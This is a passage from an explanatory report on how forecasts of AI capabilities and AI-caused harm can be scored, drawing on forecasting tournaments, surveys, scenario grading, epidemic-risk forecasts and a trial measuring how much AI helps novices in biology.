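If the harm happens in the sixth year, the evidence changes direction. The second forecaster gave that event five times the probability that the first did, which is as much evidence as 19 quiet years provide in the other direction. Combined with the five quiet years, it favours the second forecaster by about 3.3 to 1. The scores change as follows:

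| | Forecast of 2% a year | Forecast of 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score after five quiet years | 0.0004 | 0.0100 |
| Average Brier score if the harm happens in year six | 0.160 | 0.143 |
| Average logarithmic score after five quiet years | 0.020 | 0.105 |
| Average logarithmic score if the harm happens in year six | 0.669 | 0.472 |

After five years, the evidence favors the first forecaster by only 1.5 to 1, but their Brier score is 25 times better, which makes the lead look decisive. The logarithmic scores are easier to interpret because the ratio can be calculated from their difference. The five-year totals differ by 0.43, and e^0.43 is about 1.5.

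The event does not prove the second forecaster right either, because a true chance of 2% a year would still give an 11% chance of at least one event in six years.

The same calculation applies to the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, whose median answers imply a chance of roughly 15.5% that AI causes a major harm event by 2031. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance at 3%. The evidence would favour the sceptic by only 1.15 to 1 if no such event happens, and the panel by about 5 to 1 if one does.

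Quiet years are even weaker evidence against forecasts that the danger will grow. Someone who believes that AI is becoming more dangerous might put the hazard rate (the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet) at 0.5% in the first year and double it every year, reaching 8% in the fifth. Five quiet years would favour a constant rate of 2% over this forecast by only 1.06 to 1.

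People also tend to check forecasts after a disaster and ignore them in quiet years. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015), a statistical study of forecasts of extreme events, argues that even the most skilful forecasters are then bound to look bad. Suppose a third forecaster says every year that the harm is certain. In the year it happens, the third forecaster gets a perfect Brier score of 0, and the one who said 2% gets 0.96. Over 50 years with one event, the third forecaster's average is 0.98, and the average of the one who said 2% is 0.0196. Checking forecasts only after disasters therefore encourages forecasters to exaggerate.

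### Other sources of evidence

People want to know which forecaster to trust without waiting 27 years and, for a catastrophe, before it happens. Researchers can get evidence sooner in several ways, but each requires an assumption that may be false.

They can ask about many harms at once. If the two forecasters disagree in the same way about five unrelated harms, five years in which none of them happens favour the lower forecasts by 8.4 to 1, compared with 1.5 to 1 for a single harm. But harms from AI may well be related. A model that can break into one hospital can probably break into others that use the same software, so questions about a hundred hospitals could all resolve No for years and then all resolve Yes in the same month.

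If the outcomes of any two of n questions have a correlation of r, the n questions are worth about n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones for estimating how often the harms happen. With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred questions are worth about nine independent ones.

For very rare events, even a large number of independent questions may not be enough to show which of two forecasts is better. Serafini and colleagues give an example with a map of 10,000 cells. One forecast gives each cell a 0.1% chance of an earthquake, and the other gives it a third of that. Their test favours the higher forecast if more than 12 cells have an earthquake, favours the lower one if fewer than two do, and is otherwise inconclusive. If the higher forecast is exactly right, ten cells will have an earthquake on average, and the test will favour that forecast only about one time in five.

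Another approach is to lower the threshold. Cyberattacks that do $10 million of damage are much more common than ones that do $100 billion, so forecasts about them are easier to score. To learn about the large attacks, researchers need to know how quickly attacks become rarer as the damage grows. Suppose there are 100 attacks of $10 million or more each year. If the number falls by a factor of ten each time the damage grows tenfold, attacks of $100 billion or more will come about once a century. If it falls by a factor of five, they will come about once every six years. A few years of data on small attacks may not show which pattern is correct. The largest attacks may also have different causes and so fit neither pattern.

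Near misses are events that could have done great damage but did not, such as the OpenAI agent's break-in at Australia's Medicare website. If one near miss in a hundred turns into a disaster, then ten near misses a year mean roughly a 10% chance of disaster each year. Investigators can estimate that ratio from experience for familiar accidents, but nobody can estimate it for a kind of disaster that has never happened. The count of near misses, like the FBI's figure for losses, also depends on what companies report.

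Leading indicators are earlier events that should change people's estimate of how likely the eventual harm is. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, and generated 75 forecasting questions about such indicators for AI risk. Suppose someone gives a catastrophe a 5% chance. They think a warning sign is 30% likely to appear by 2028, and would raise their estimate to 10% if it did. To be consistent, they must lower their estimate to about 2.9% if the sign does not appear, because 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2.9% is about 5%.

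The 30% can be scored in 2028, but the 10% and the 2.9% cannot. Two people could forecast the warning sign equally well and still disagree completely about what it means. A good record on indicators is therefore evidence that a person understands AI progress, but only indirect evidence that their forecast of catastrophe is sound.

Controlled trials avoid some of these problems because researchers create the comparison, as in the trial that tested novices in a laboratory with and without AI. A forecaster can predict the result and get a score within months. But a trial measures only uplift, which is one of several factors in the total damage, so it cannot resolve a disagreement between forecasters about the number of attackers. Volunteers on a safe task may also behave differently from criminals.

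### Reciprocal scoring

Ordinary rewards for accurate forecasts don't work when a question takes too long to settle or when nobody would survive to collect. A bet that AI will kill everyone by 2040 can never pay the person who makes it, so market prices would underestimate the risk even if every trader were rational. Sempere notes a similar problem with good outcomes, since winning a bet that AI will make everyone immensely rich would be worth very little once everyone was rich.

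Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting what another skilled group will say. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a version in which the organisers recruit forecasters with strong records, divide them into two teams that do not communicate, and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. The organisers can pay as soon as the forecasts are in.

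The method relies on people expecting one another to look for the truth. *Astral Codex Ten's Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer that people choose without communicating because each expects the others to choose it. Karger and colleagues give the example of Anna, Bob and Charlie, who forecast how many people pandemics will kill over the next century and win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick internet search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, none of them could gain by changing their answer alone.

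But suppose that Anna always does the serious work, and that Bob and Charlie know that at least one of the three does. If they also expect everyone who does the work to reach the same answer, they can win only by doing it too. That expectation is plausible for pandemic deaths, which have a long historical record, but much less so for AI catastrophe, where capable people have studied the same arguments for years and still disagree.

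Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 members of the public in June 2021. Participants forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, the price of oil and the temperature in New York. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, and a second for prizes for matching the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters. A third group received prizes at random.

On the main measure, the first two groups were almost equally accurate, with median standardised errors of −0.53 and −0.52 (lower is better). The group with random prizes scored −0.34, and the superforecasters scored −0.87. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of forecasts, the group that competed on accuracy did somewhat better than the group that tried to match the superforecasters.

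This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try, but weaker evidence that it works for distant or unprecedented events. The superforecasters were accurate about what would happen later that month, so people who tried to match their forecasts were trying to match something close to the truth. Nobody knows whether a panel's forecast of AI risk in 2100 is similarly accurate.

A second study, from August 2020, tried the method on questions whose answers nobody could check. Two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, and how the totals would change under 13 policies, such as a mask mandate. The teams did not communicate, but their estimates of the lives each policy would save in 2020 ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 (1 would mean identical rankings).

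The forecasters were much less successful with the death tolls, which later data could check. Their median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths. The actual figure was just under 379,000, which was within the range they considered plausible and close to the 75th percentile of their forecasts. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September.

Reciprocal scoring cannot detect an error that both teams share. The forecasters read many of the same epidemiological models and news stories, so when those were too optimistic, both teams could agree and be wrong. Later studies supported parts of their policy ranking, such as the low rank of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people, but found only weak evidence for the three-week stay-at-home order that the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy.

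The method can also discourage people from reporting what they believe. Someone who thinks a harm has a 10% chance but expects the other team's median to be 2% should answer 2% if they care only about the prize. After the COVID-19 tournament, seven of the 19 participants who completed an anonymous survey said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, although they put the average difference at only 15%.

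Karger and colleagues reply that large, well-informed teams reduce the problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding a piece of information, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%. A forecaster who finds it can assume that the other team will too. But this helps only with facts that people can find and would interpret in the same way, so it doesn't help a forecaster whose different interpretation of the same facts is correct.

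That limitation matters for disputes about AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who were very worried about AI overestimated how pessimistic other people's long-range forecasts would be. They would have done badly under reciprocal scoring, even if their own forecasts of the risk were correct.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022), present reciprocal scoring as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores. They also suggest using similar methods to judge how informative a question is and how much a policy would reduce the risk. Reciprocal scoring is a reasonable way to get a group to think carefully about these questions, but the result is still the group's considered opinion, and readers have to decide how far to trust it.

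### Warnings that people act on

If a predicted harm does not occur, the forecast may have been wrong, or the warning may have led people to prevent the harm. An ordinary score counts both cases as mistakes.

The year-2000 computer bug arose because many programs stored the year as two digits. Engineers warned that these programs would read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and there were few serious failures when the date came.

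The engineers were right about the fault. They could test their claim before January 2000 by setting the clock forward on a copy of a system and watching it fail. It is less clear how much damage the repairs prevented. Countries that spent much less, such as Italy and South Korea, also had few serious failures, which suggests that the more extreme warnings were exaggerated. But those countries benefited from software that companies elsewhere had already repaired, so their experience does not show what would have happened if nobody had acted.

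A forecaster can make a warning clearer by stating the chance of harm if nobody acts. For example, they might give a harm a 30% chance if nobody acts and 3% if people take precautions, while a sceptic says 3% in either case. If nobody acts and the harm does not happen, the evidence favours the sceptic by 0.97 / 0.70, or about 1.4 to 1. If people take precautions and the harm does not happen, the outcome favours neither forecaster, because both gave it a 97% chance. In that case, someone who had said only "30%" would get a Brier score of 0.09, while the forecaster who gave both figures would get 0.0009.

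People acted because of the 30% figure, and once they had acted, nobody could score it. Forecasting sites usually cancel a conditional question if its condition is not met. This also distorts the record, because if officials act on the warnings they find most convincing, the only forecasts of what would happen without action that get scored are the ones they found unconvincing.

An unconditional forecast may not have a correct answer. Suppose a government will take precautions if the published chance of a harm is 5% or more, and those precautions would reduce the true chance from 10% to 1%. Publishing a figure of 5% or more would lower the chance to 1%, while publishing a lower figure would leave it at 10%, so no published figure would be correct.

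At a discussion described in the Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting*, the disaster-management specialist Juliette Kayyem said that officials should judge their work by the harm they avoid. If 4,000 people die in a disaster that could have killed 100,000, they have done well. This is a better standard than asking whether anything bad happened. But the 100,000 is a forecast of what would happen if officials did nothing, and officials who want to look successful have a reason to overestimate it.

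Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to withhold Claude Mythos Preview from general release raises the same problem. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) reports that the company gave the model only to selected partners, so that the software industry would have time to prepare. The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the partners formed a consortium to strengthen existing software against such models.

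The decision implies a forecast that attackers would have done serious damage with the model if Anthropic had released it at once. Anthropic did not, so nobody can score that forecast directly. If no wave of attacks follows, supporters can credit the delay and the repairs, and sceptics can say the danger was never great.

An absence of attacks is stronger evidence that the warning was exaggerated if other models were about as capable as Mythos. The Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) describes a letter in which more than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting software flaws but "not uniquely good". They were asking the US government to lift restrictions on the models, so they had a reason to play down the danger. But if they were right,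 attackers could have used other models all along, and withholding Mythos would have prevented less harm. The repairs could still explain some of the absence of attacks.

Researchers can test the experts' claim without waiting for an attack. They could give several models the unrepaired version of the same software and count the flaws each model finds and exploits. Like the engineers' tests with the clock set forward, this would show whether the weakness was real and whether other models could have exploited it, but not how many criminals would have tried.

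## How well people have forecast what AI systems can do

Forecasts of what AI systems can do are easier to score than forecasts of harm. Test results are usually available within a year or two, and scoring them doesn't require deciding whether AI caused a particular harm.

The early record is mixed. In 2016, 352 AI researchers estimated when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school essay or folding laundry. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their answers with events in 2023 and judged that they had got the speed of progress about right overall. But the language models of 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence. In 2021, for instance, superforecasters expected the best model to score 57% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, by June 2022. The actual score was 68%.

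### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, the Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics, and they had incentives to forecast accurately and argue persuasively. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four of these concerned AI's results on benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

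| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, these ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But the same improvements in language models led to all four, so together they may provide little more evidence than one would.

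Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster also expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but they captured 0.01 million. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts in both fields, so they were more accurate than the experts on climate technology and less accurate on AI.

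Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. Individual participants failed to beat the no-change and trend rules, but taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. A median helps most when people's errors go in different directions and cancel out, so it could not correct the Olympiad forecasts, where both groups erred in the same direction.

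### Accuracy and beliefs about catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute also examined whether short-term accuracy could show whose views on long-term risk to trust. It found that participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had close to zero correlation with their estimates of how likely various catastrophes were by 2100, and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

This tournament therefore doesn't show that the best forecasters are relaxed about AI or frightened of it. But it is also weak evidence that forecasting skill and beliefs about AI are unrelated. The result rests on only thirty-eight questions, and some of them concerned weapons, renewable energy or carbon capture, which may reveal little about how well a person understands AI. Many also involved unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that barely moved. Nearly everyone does well on such questions,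 so luck has a large effect on who ranks highest.

Luck pulls a measured correlation towards zero. Suppose that the true correlation between forecasting skill and low estimates of risk is 0.3, but that skill accounts for only 16% of the variation in people's scores. The measured correlation would then be about

0.3 × √0.16 = 0.12.

With 169 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so the institute would probably have missed this one.

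Scoring people on the AI questions alone would be more relevant but would leave even fewer results to judge them by. More results will come in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has by then affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters considered this 1% likely and experts 9%.

### The AI Digest survey of forecasts for 2025

Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the results.

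Most respondents came from AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Nearly three-quarters reported some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that these machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The survey therefore tests how well people who expect and fear fast progress can predict the coming year.

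| | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; a strong reference solution scores 1) | about 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
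| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Epoch AI concludes that the respondents were mostly right about benchmarks. That is fair for RE-Bench and FrontierMath but generous for OSWorld, where the respondents expected a rise of about 36 points and the actual rise was 48. Epoch AI reached this conclusion when the best known OSWorld score was 66.3%, and later corrected that figure to 72.6%.

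Respondents expected the top score on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, to rise by 27 points, but it rose by 47. They underestimated the rise partly because AI Digest had told them that the best score so far was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45%. Some respondents also thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny.

The forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect partly by accident. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that it scored about 24%. The median forecast made before the announcement was lower than that, so o3 had exceeded it before 2025 began. The median forecast made after the announcement was about 10% too high. The overall median was 40% because it combined forecasts that were too low with forecasts that were too high.

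The respondents' uncertainty about the five benchmarks was also about right. Some gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the answer, and on average 81% of those ranges did. Carlini's readers had done much worse with their 90% ranges. For revenue, however, only 58% of the respondents' ranges contained the answer.

Some of the error in the revenue forecasts came from AI Digest's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which included an OpenAI figure from August 2024. By December the three companies were earning about $6.4 billion a year. The median forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose by a factor of about 4.8.

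Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, made the same mistake. She reports in her review on Planned Obsolescence that she predicted revenue of about $17 billion and was too optimistic about every benchmark except FrontierMath. A separate group of eight forecasters in Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* predicted $16.3 billion.

Respondents overestimated public concern by a larger proportion, forecasting about three times the actual figure. Some expected job losses and safety fears to push AI up the list of national problems. But the measure is crude, because it leaves out people who worry a good deal about AI if they worry more about the economy.

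### OpenAI's own risk levels

AI Digest also asked about the risk levels that OpenAI assigned to its models, which could be low, medium, high or critical. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity level would rise from low to medium, a 65% chance that the autonomy level would do the same, and only a 30% chance that the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats would rise from medium to high. All three levels rose. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, and AI Digest cancelled the question about it.

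This record looks much better if one question is excluded. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the framework that the questions referred to, and in May Binksmith and colleagues expected to cancel the question about chemical and biological threats as well. Instead, it eventually resolved Yes. The median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26 with that question and 0.14 without it, where lower is better and answering 50% every time would score 0.25.

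Respondents missed this rise mainly because they did not expect models to give people with only basic training much help in creating such a threat. Some also thought that OpenAI would be reluctant to report that its products had become more dangerous. Questions like this require respondents to forecast both what a model can do and what its developer will disclose.

### Forecasts scored in late 2026

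Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own, with events up to October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less. He also found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Developments they predicted would happen in six months generally took six to 18 months.

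Todd joined the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel in August 2025 and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most of the panel. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026. More than six months before Todd's forecast, AI Digest's respondents had predicted a score of 40% for the end of 2025, so the information needed for a better estimate was available.

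The panel did no better on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026, again more than most, but the best system reached 53% a year before that. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, only the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60% on the test's hard problems by 2030.

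METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the "time horizon" of AI, the length of software task it can complete with 80% reliability, much as AISI does for cyber tasks. This figure also rose faster than forecast. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the time horizon was 1.5 hours, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, while people were still answering, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Todd's forecast of six hours looked on track in October.

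The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports a less sceptical forecast. Its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd had given a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027. He had expected a bigger gap between AI's ability to answer hard questions with known answers and its ability to have new ideas.

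Scoring forecasts before their deadline tends to make forecasters look too cautious, because a forecast of 30% by December has already failed if the score reaches 40% in June, while a forecast of 90% could still come true if the score is 50% in October. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 could also still come true, though he suspects it was too high. Early scoring cannot explain misses as large as the one on FrontierMath, but the balance between forecasts that predicted too little progress and those that predicted too much may shift somewhat once the year is over.

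Todd attributes his errors partly to not knowing, in early 2025, whether AI progress would continue at the faster rate it had reached in 2024. He often chose a figure halfway between that rate and the earlier one. He also misjudged how test scores rise. If a score has doubled from 2% to 4% in six months, a forecaster who adds two points every six months will expect 10% after another year and a half, while one who keeps doubling it will expect 32%.

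### The grading of *AI 2027*

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario with many figures that describes how AI might progress to superintelligence by the end of 2027. Its authors have good records on shorter-term questions. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, came 41st of 413 in the AI Digest survey, and his colleague Thomas Larsen came 16th, according to the group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

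The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (early 2026) estimates that progress was about 65% as fast as in the group's own AI 2027 scenario. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

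The overall figure depends on how the predictions are weighted. The group averaged across categories such as revenue and computing power. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives 75%, but seven of those are about computing power, which the group considers less informative. An error in a published graph also affected one result. The time horizon for coding was on pace, at 104%, when measured against the trajectory that the authors' model had actually produced, but at 66% when measured against the mistaken graph.

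In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised the overall estimate to between 70% and 90% (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). They had dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the two grades are not strictly comparable. They reported that the biggest error was again in public concern about AI, which had not risen in the poll they used. The scenario also had the Chinese government bringing the country's AI projects together by mid-2026, but the authors saw no sign that this had happened.

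Then the group's assessment changed again. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in November that, if METR is right, this acceleration is five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration by November. METR's estimate is very uncertain, though, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

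Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead became more cautious during 2025, but in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) they brought their forecasts forward because AI was improving at coding faster than they had expected. Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027. One forecaster at the forecasting company FutureSearch who had predicted slower progress wrote a year later that the scenario had seemed farfetched, but that many of its details had come close to reality.

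Measuring the pace helps correct a forecast, but it doesn't produce a score like the Brier score, because the scenario has no probabilities. Todd notes that the scenario was the course of events its authors thought most likely, which came earlier than their median forecast. If events move at 65% of the predicted speed, a scenario may be a good guide to their order and still be years wrong about their dates. Hit rates have a similar weakness. The State of AI Report, an annual review, counts 33 of its 69 past predictions as correct and 13 as partly correct, but without probabilities nobody can tell how surprising each event was.

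### Which way the errors go

Todd's claim that almost everyone underestimated progress over the last 18 months does not hold for every quantity or period. Respondents to AI Digest's survey, *AI 2027* and a small Metaculus group, which predicted 89%, all overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified in 2025. Forecasters also overestimated public concern.

Forecasters have most underestimated quantities that were multiplying from a low starting point, such as revenue, time horizons and scores on very hard tests. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, were already high and had little room to rise. Epoch AI found that all the models it had tested had together solved only 87% of the problems. Public concern depends less on AI's abilities than on what else people are worried about. This pattern is tentative because there are so few cases, but it fits the results better than a general rule that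 people expect too little.

Errors can also compound over longer forecasts. The median AI Digest respondent expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold in a year when it grew 4.8-fold, so actual revenue was 1.4 times the forecast. If the same error were repeated each year, actual revenue would be 2.8 times the forecast after three years. This may be one reason the 2022 tournament's forecasts look so much worse than those made for a single year.

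In the AI Digest survey, people who thought machines would surpass humans at every task by 2030 expected higher scores on tests such as FrontierMath than people who expected it later. But their benchmark forecasts were no more accurate, and if anything slightly less accurate (p = 0.39). Some people expect slow progress overall because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to useful work, and they can still predict benchmark scores well.

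Forecasters who learn that they have underestimated progress may also overcorrect, as AI Digest's respondents did on FrontierMath after o3. Superforecasters, who were the most sceptical group in 2022, have since revised their views of AI's eventual impact by more than experts have. In the spring 2026 survey, their median date for AI that can complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability was 2028, two years earlier than the experts'. Anyone who still adjusts superforecasters' estimates towards faster progress because of their record in the tournament would be adjusting forecasts that are already faster than the experts'.

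## How well people have forecast the damage AI does

Forecasters have mostly underestimated what AI systems can do, but that does not mean they have underestimated the damage. For AI to help someone do harm, that person has to get access to a capable system and want to misuse it. The system has to make them better at the real task, which may be very different from the test it scored well on. Their attempt has to succeed, and the defences have to fail. Anyone who forecasts harm is implicitly estimating how likely each of these conditions is.

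### How errors multiply

In this invented example, a forecaster sets every link 50% too high:

| Link | True value | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| People with access to the AI's help | 2 million | 3 million |
| Share who try to do harm in a given year | 10 in a million | 15 in a million |
| Share of those whom the AI makes capable of it | 10% | 15% |
| Share of capable attackers who carry out the attack | 20% | 30% |
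| Share of attacks that get past the defences | 10% | 15% |
| Successful attacks per year | 0.04 | 0.30 |

The forecaster expects an attack about every three years, when the true rate is one every 25 years. Five errors each multiply the estimate by 1.5, which makes it 7.6 times too high (1.5⁵), although none of them would look bad on its own. The last error is believing that defences stop 85% of attacks when they stop 90%, which raises the expected share that get through from 10% to 15%.

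If the errors are unrelated and each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, the errors partly cancel, and the total is typically off by a factor of about 2.5. But the errors often have a common cause. Someone who is very impressed by AI may overestimate how many people will misuse it, how much it will help them and how badly defenders will cope.

There is also a limit to how much improving one link can increase the damage. If half of all attackers already plan well enough, an AI can at most double the damage by improving their planning, however high it scores on a test of planning.

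In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) built a chain of this kind for an attack in which one person or a very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. His six-part model gives a 0.15% chance of such an epidemic each year without advanced AI help. He then supposes that AI enables an extra 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps attackers to plan. The chance rises to about 1% a year, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Part of the increase comes from his assumption that the share of those graduates who attempt an attack would double.

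He acknowledges that his estimates are very uncertain. His 90% range is 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI help and 0.15% to 13% with it, so the top of each range is at least 70 times the bottom. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave similar medians, 0.1% and 0.6%. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but they were filling in the same model, so an error in its structure would affect all the estimates.

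### The 2025 forecasts of epidemic risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The institute asked them how likely a "human-caused epidemic" with more than 100,000 deaths would be in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%.

The institute then asked how this would change in 13 scenarios about AI's abilities. In one, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about experiments that have gone wrong. The median expert's forecast rose to 1.5% in that scenario.

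Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, a few months after they answered. The institute thinks AI had probably also met another of its conditions, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

The experts were clearly wrong about the capability, by at least five years. Their forecast of the harm is still unresolved, and will remain largely so at the end of 2028. If no such epidemic happens that year, that outcome will have been only 1.01 times as likely under a forecast of 0.3% as under one of 1.5%.

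A later survey suggests that forecasters did not raise their estimate of the risk to 1.5% once AI had met the condition. In the second half of 2025, after o3 had passed the test, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists how likely a human-caused outbreak was in 2028. The median was again 0.3%, although this question was slightly broader and also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage.

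The two groups may not have been the same people, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. But if passing the test multiplied the risk by five, the new median should have been much higher. The first group probably took a high score as a sign of other changes, such as AI being able to coach a beginner through laboratory work. AI reached that score early, but it wasn't clear that those other changes had happened too.

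The later group also disagreed widely. Their median estimate of the risk was 0.3%, but a quarter of them put it at 0.005% or less and a quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference.

In another scenario in the first survey, AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, and the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. That fell to 0.4% if AI companies guarded against jailbreaking (tricks that get a model to answer requests it should refuse) and the law required companies that make genetic material to screen customers and orders. The experts expected these measures to remove about nine-tenths of the added risk, even with the AI's ability unchanged. The final figure depends more on whether they are right about the measures than on most disputes about test scores.

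### The Active Site trial

The risk depends on what people can do with a model's answers, which the model's test scores don't measure. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on this so far, which Active Site ran between June and August 2025.

The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly divided them into two groups. One group could use the internet but not language models. The other could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the filters that normally block dangerous answers turned off. Participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on tasks that model the steps of producing a virus. The main measure was how many completed all three core tasks.

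While the trial was running, the 77 people in the institute's survey predicted the result:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 0.8 |

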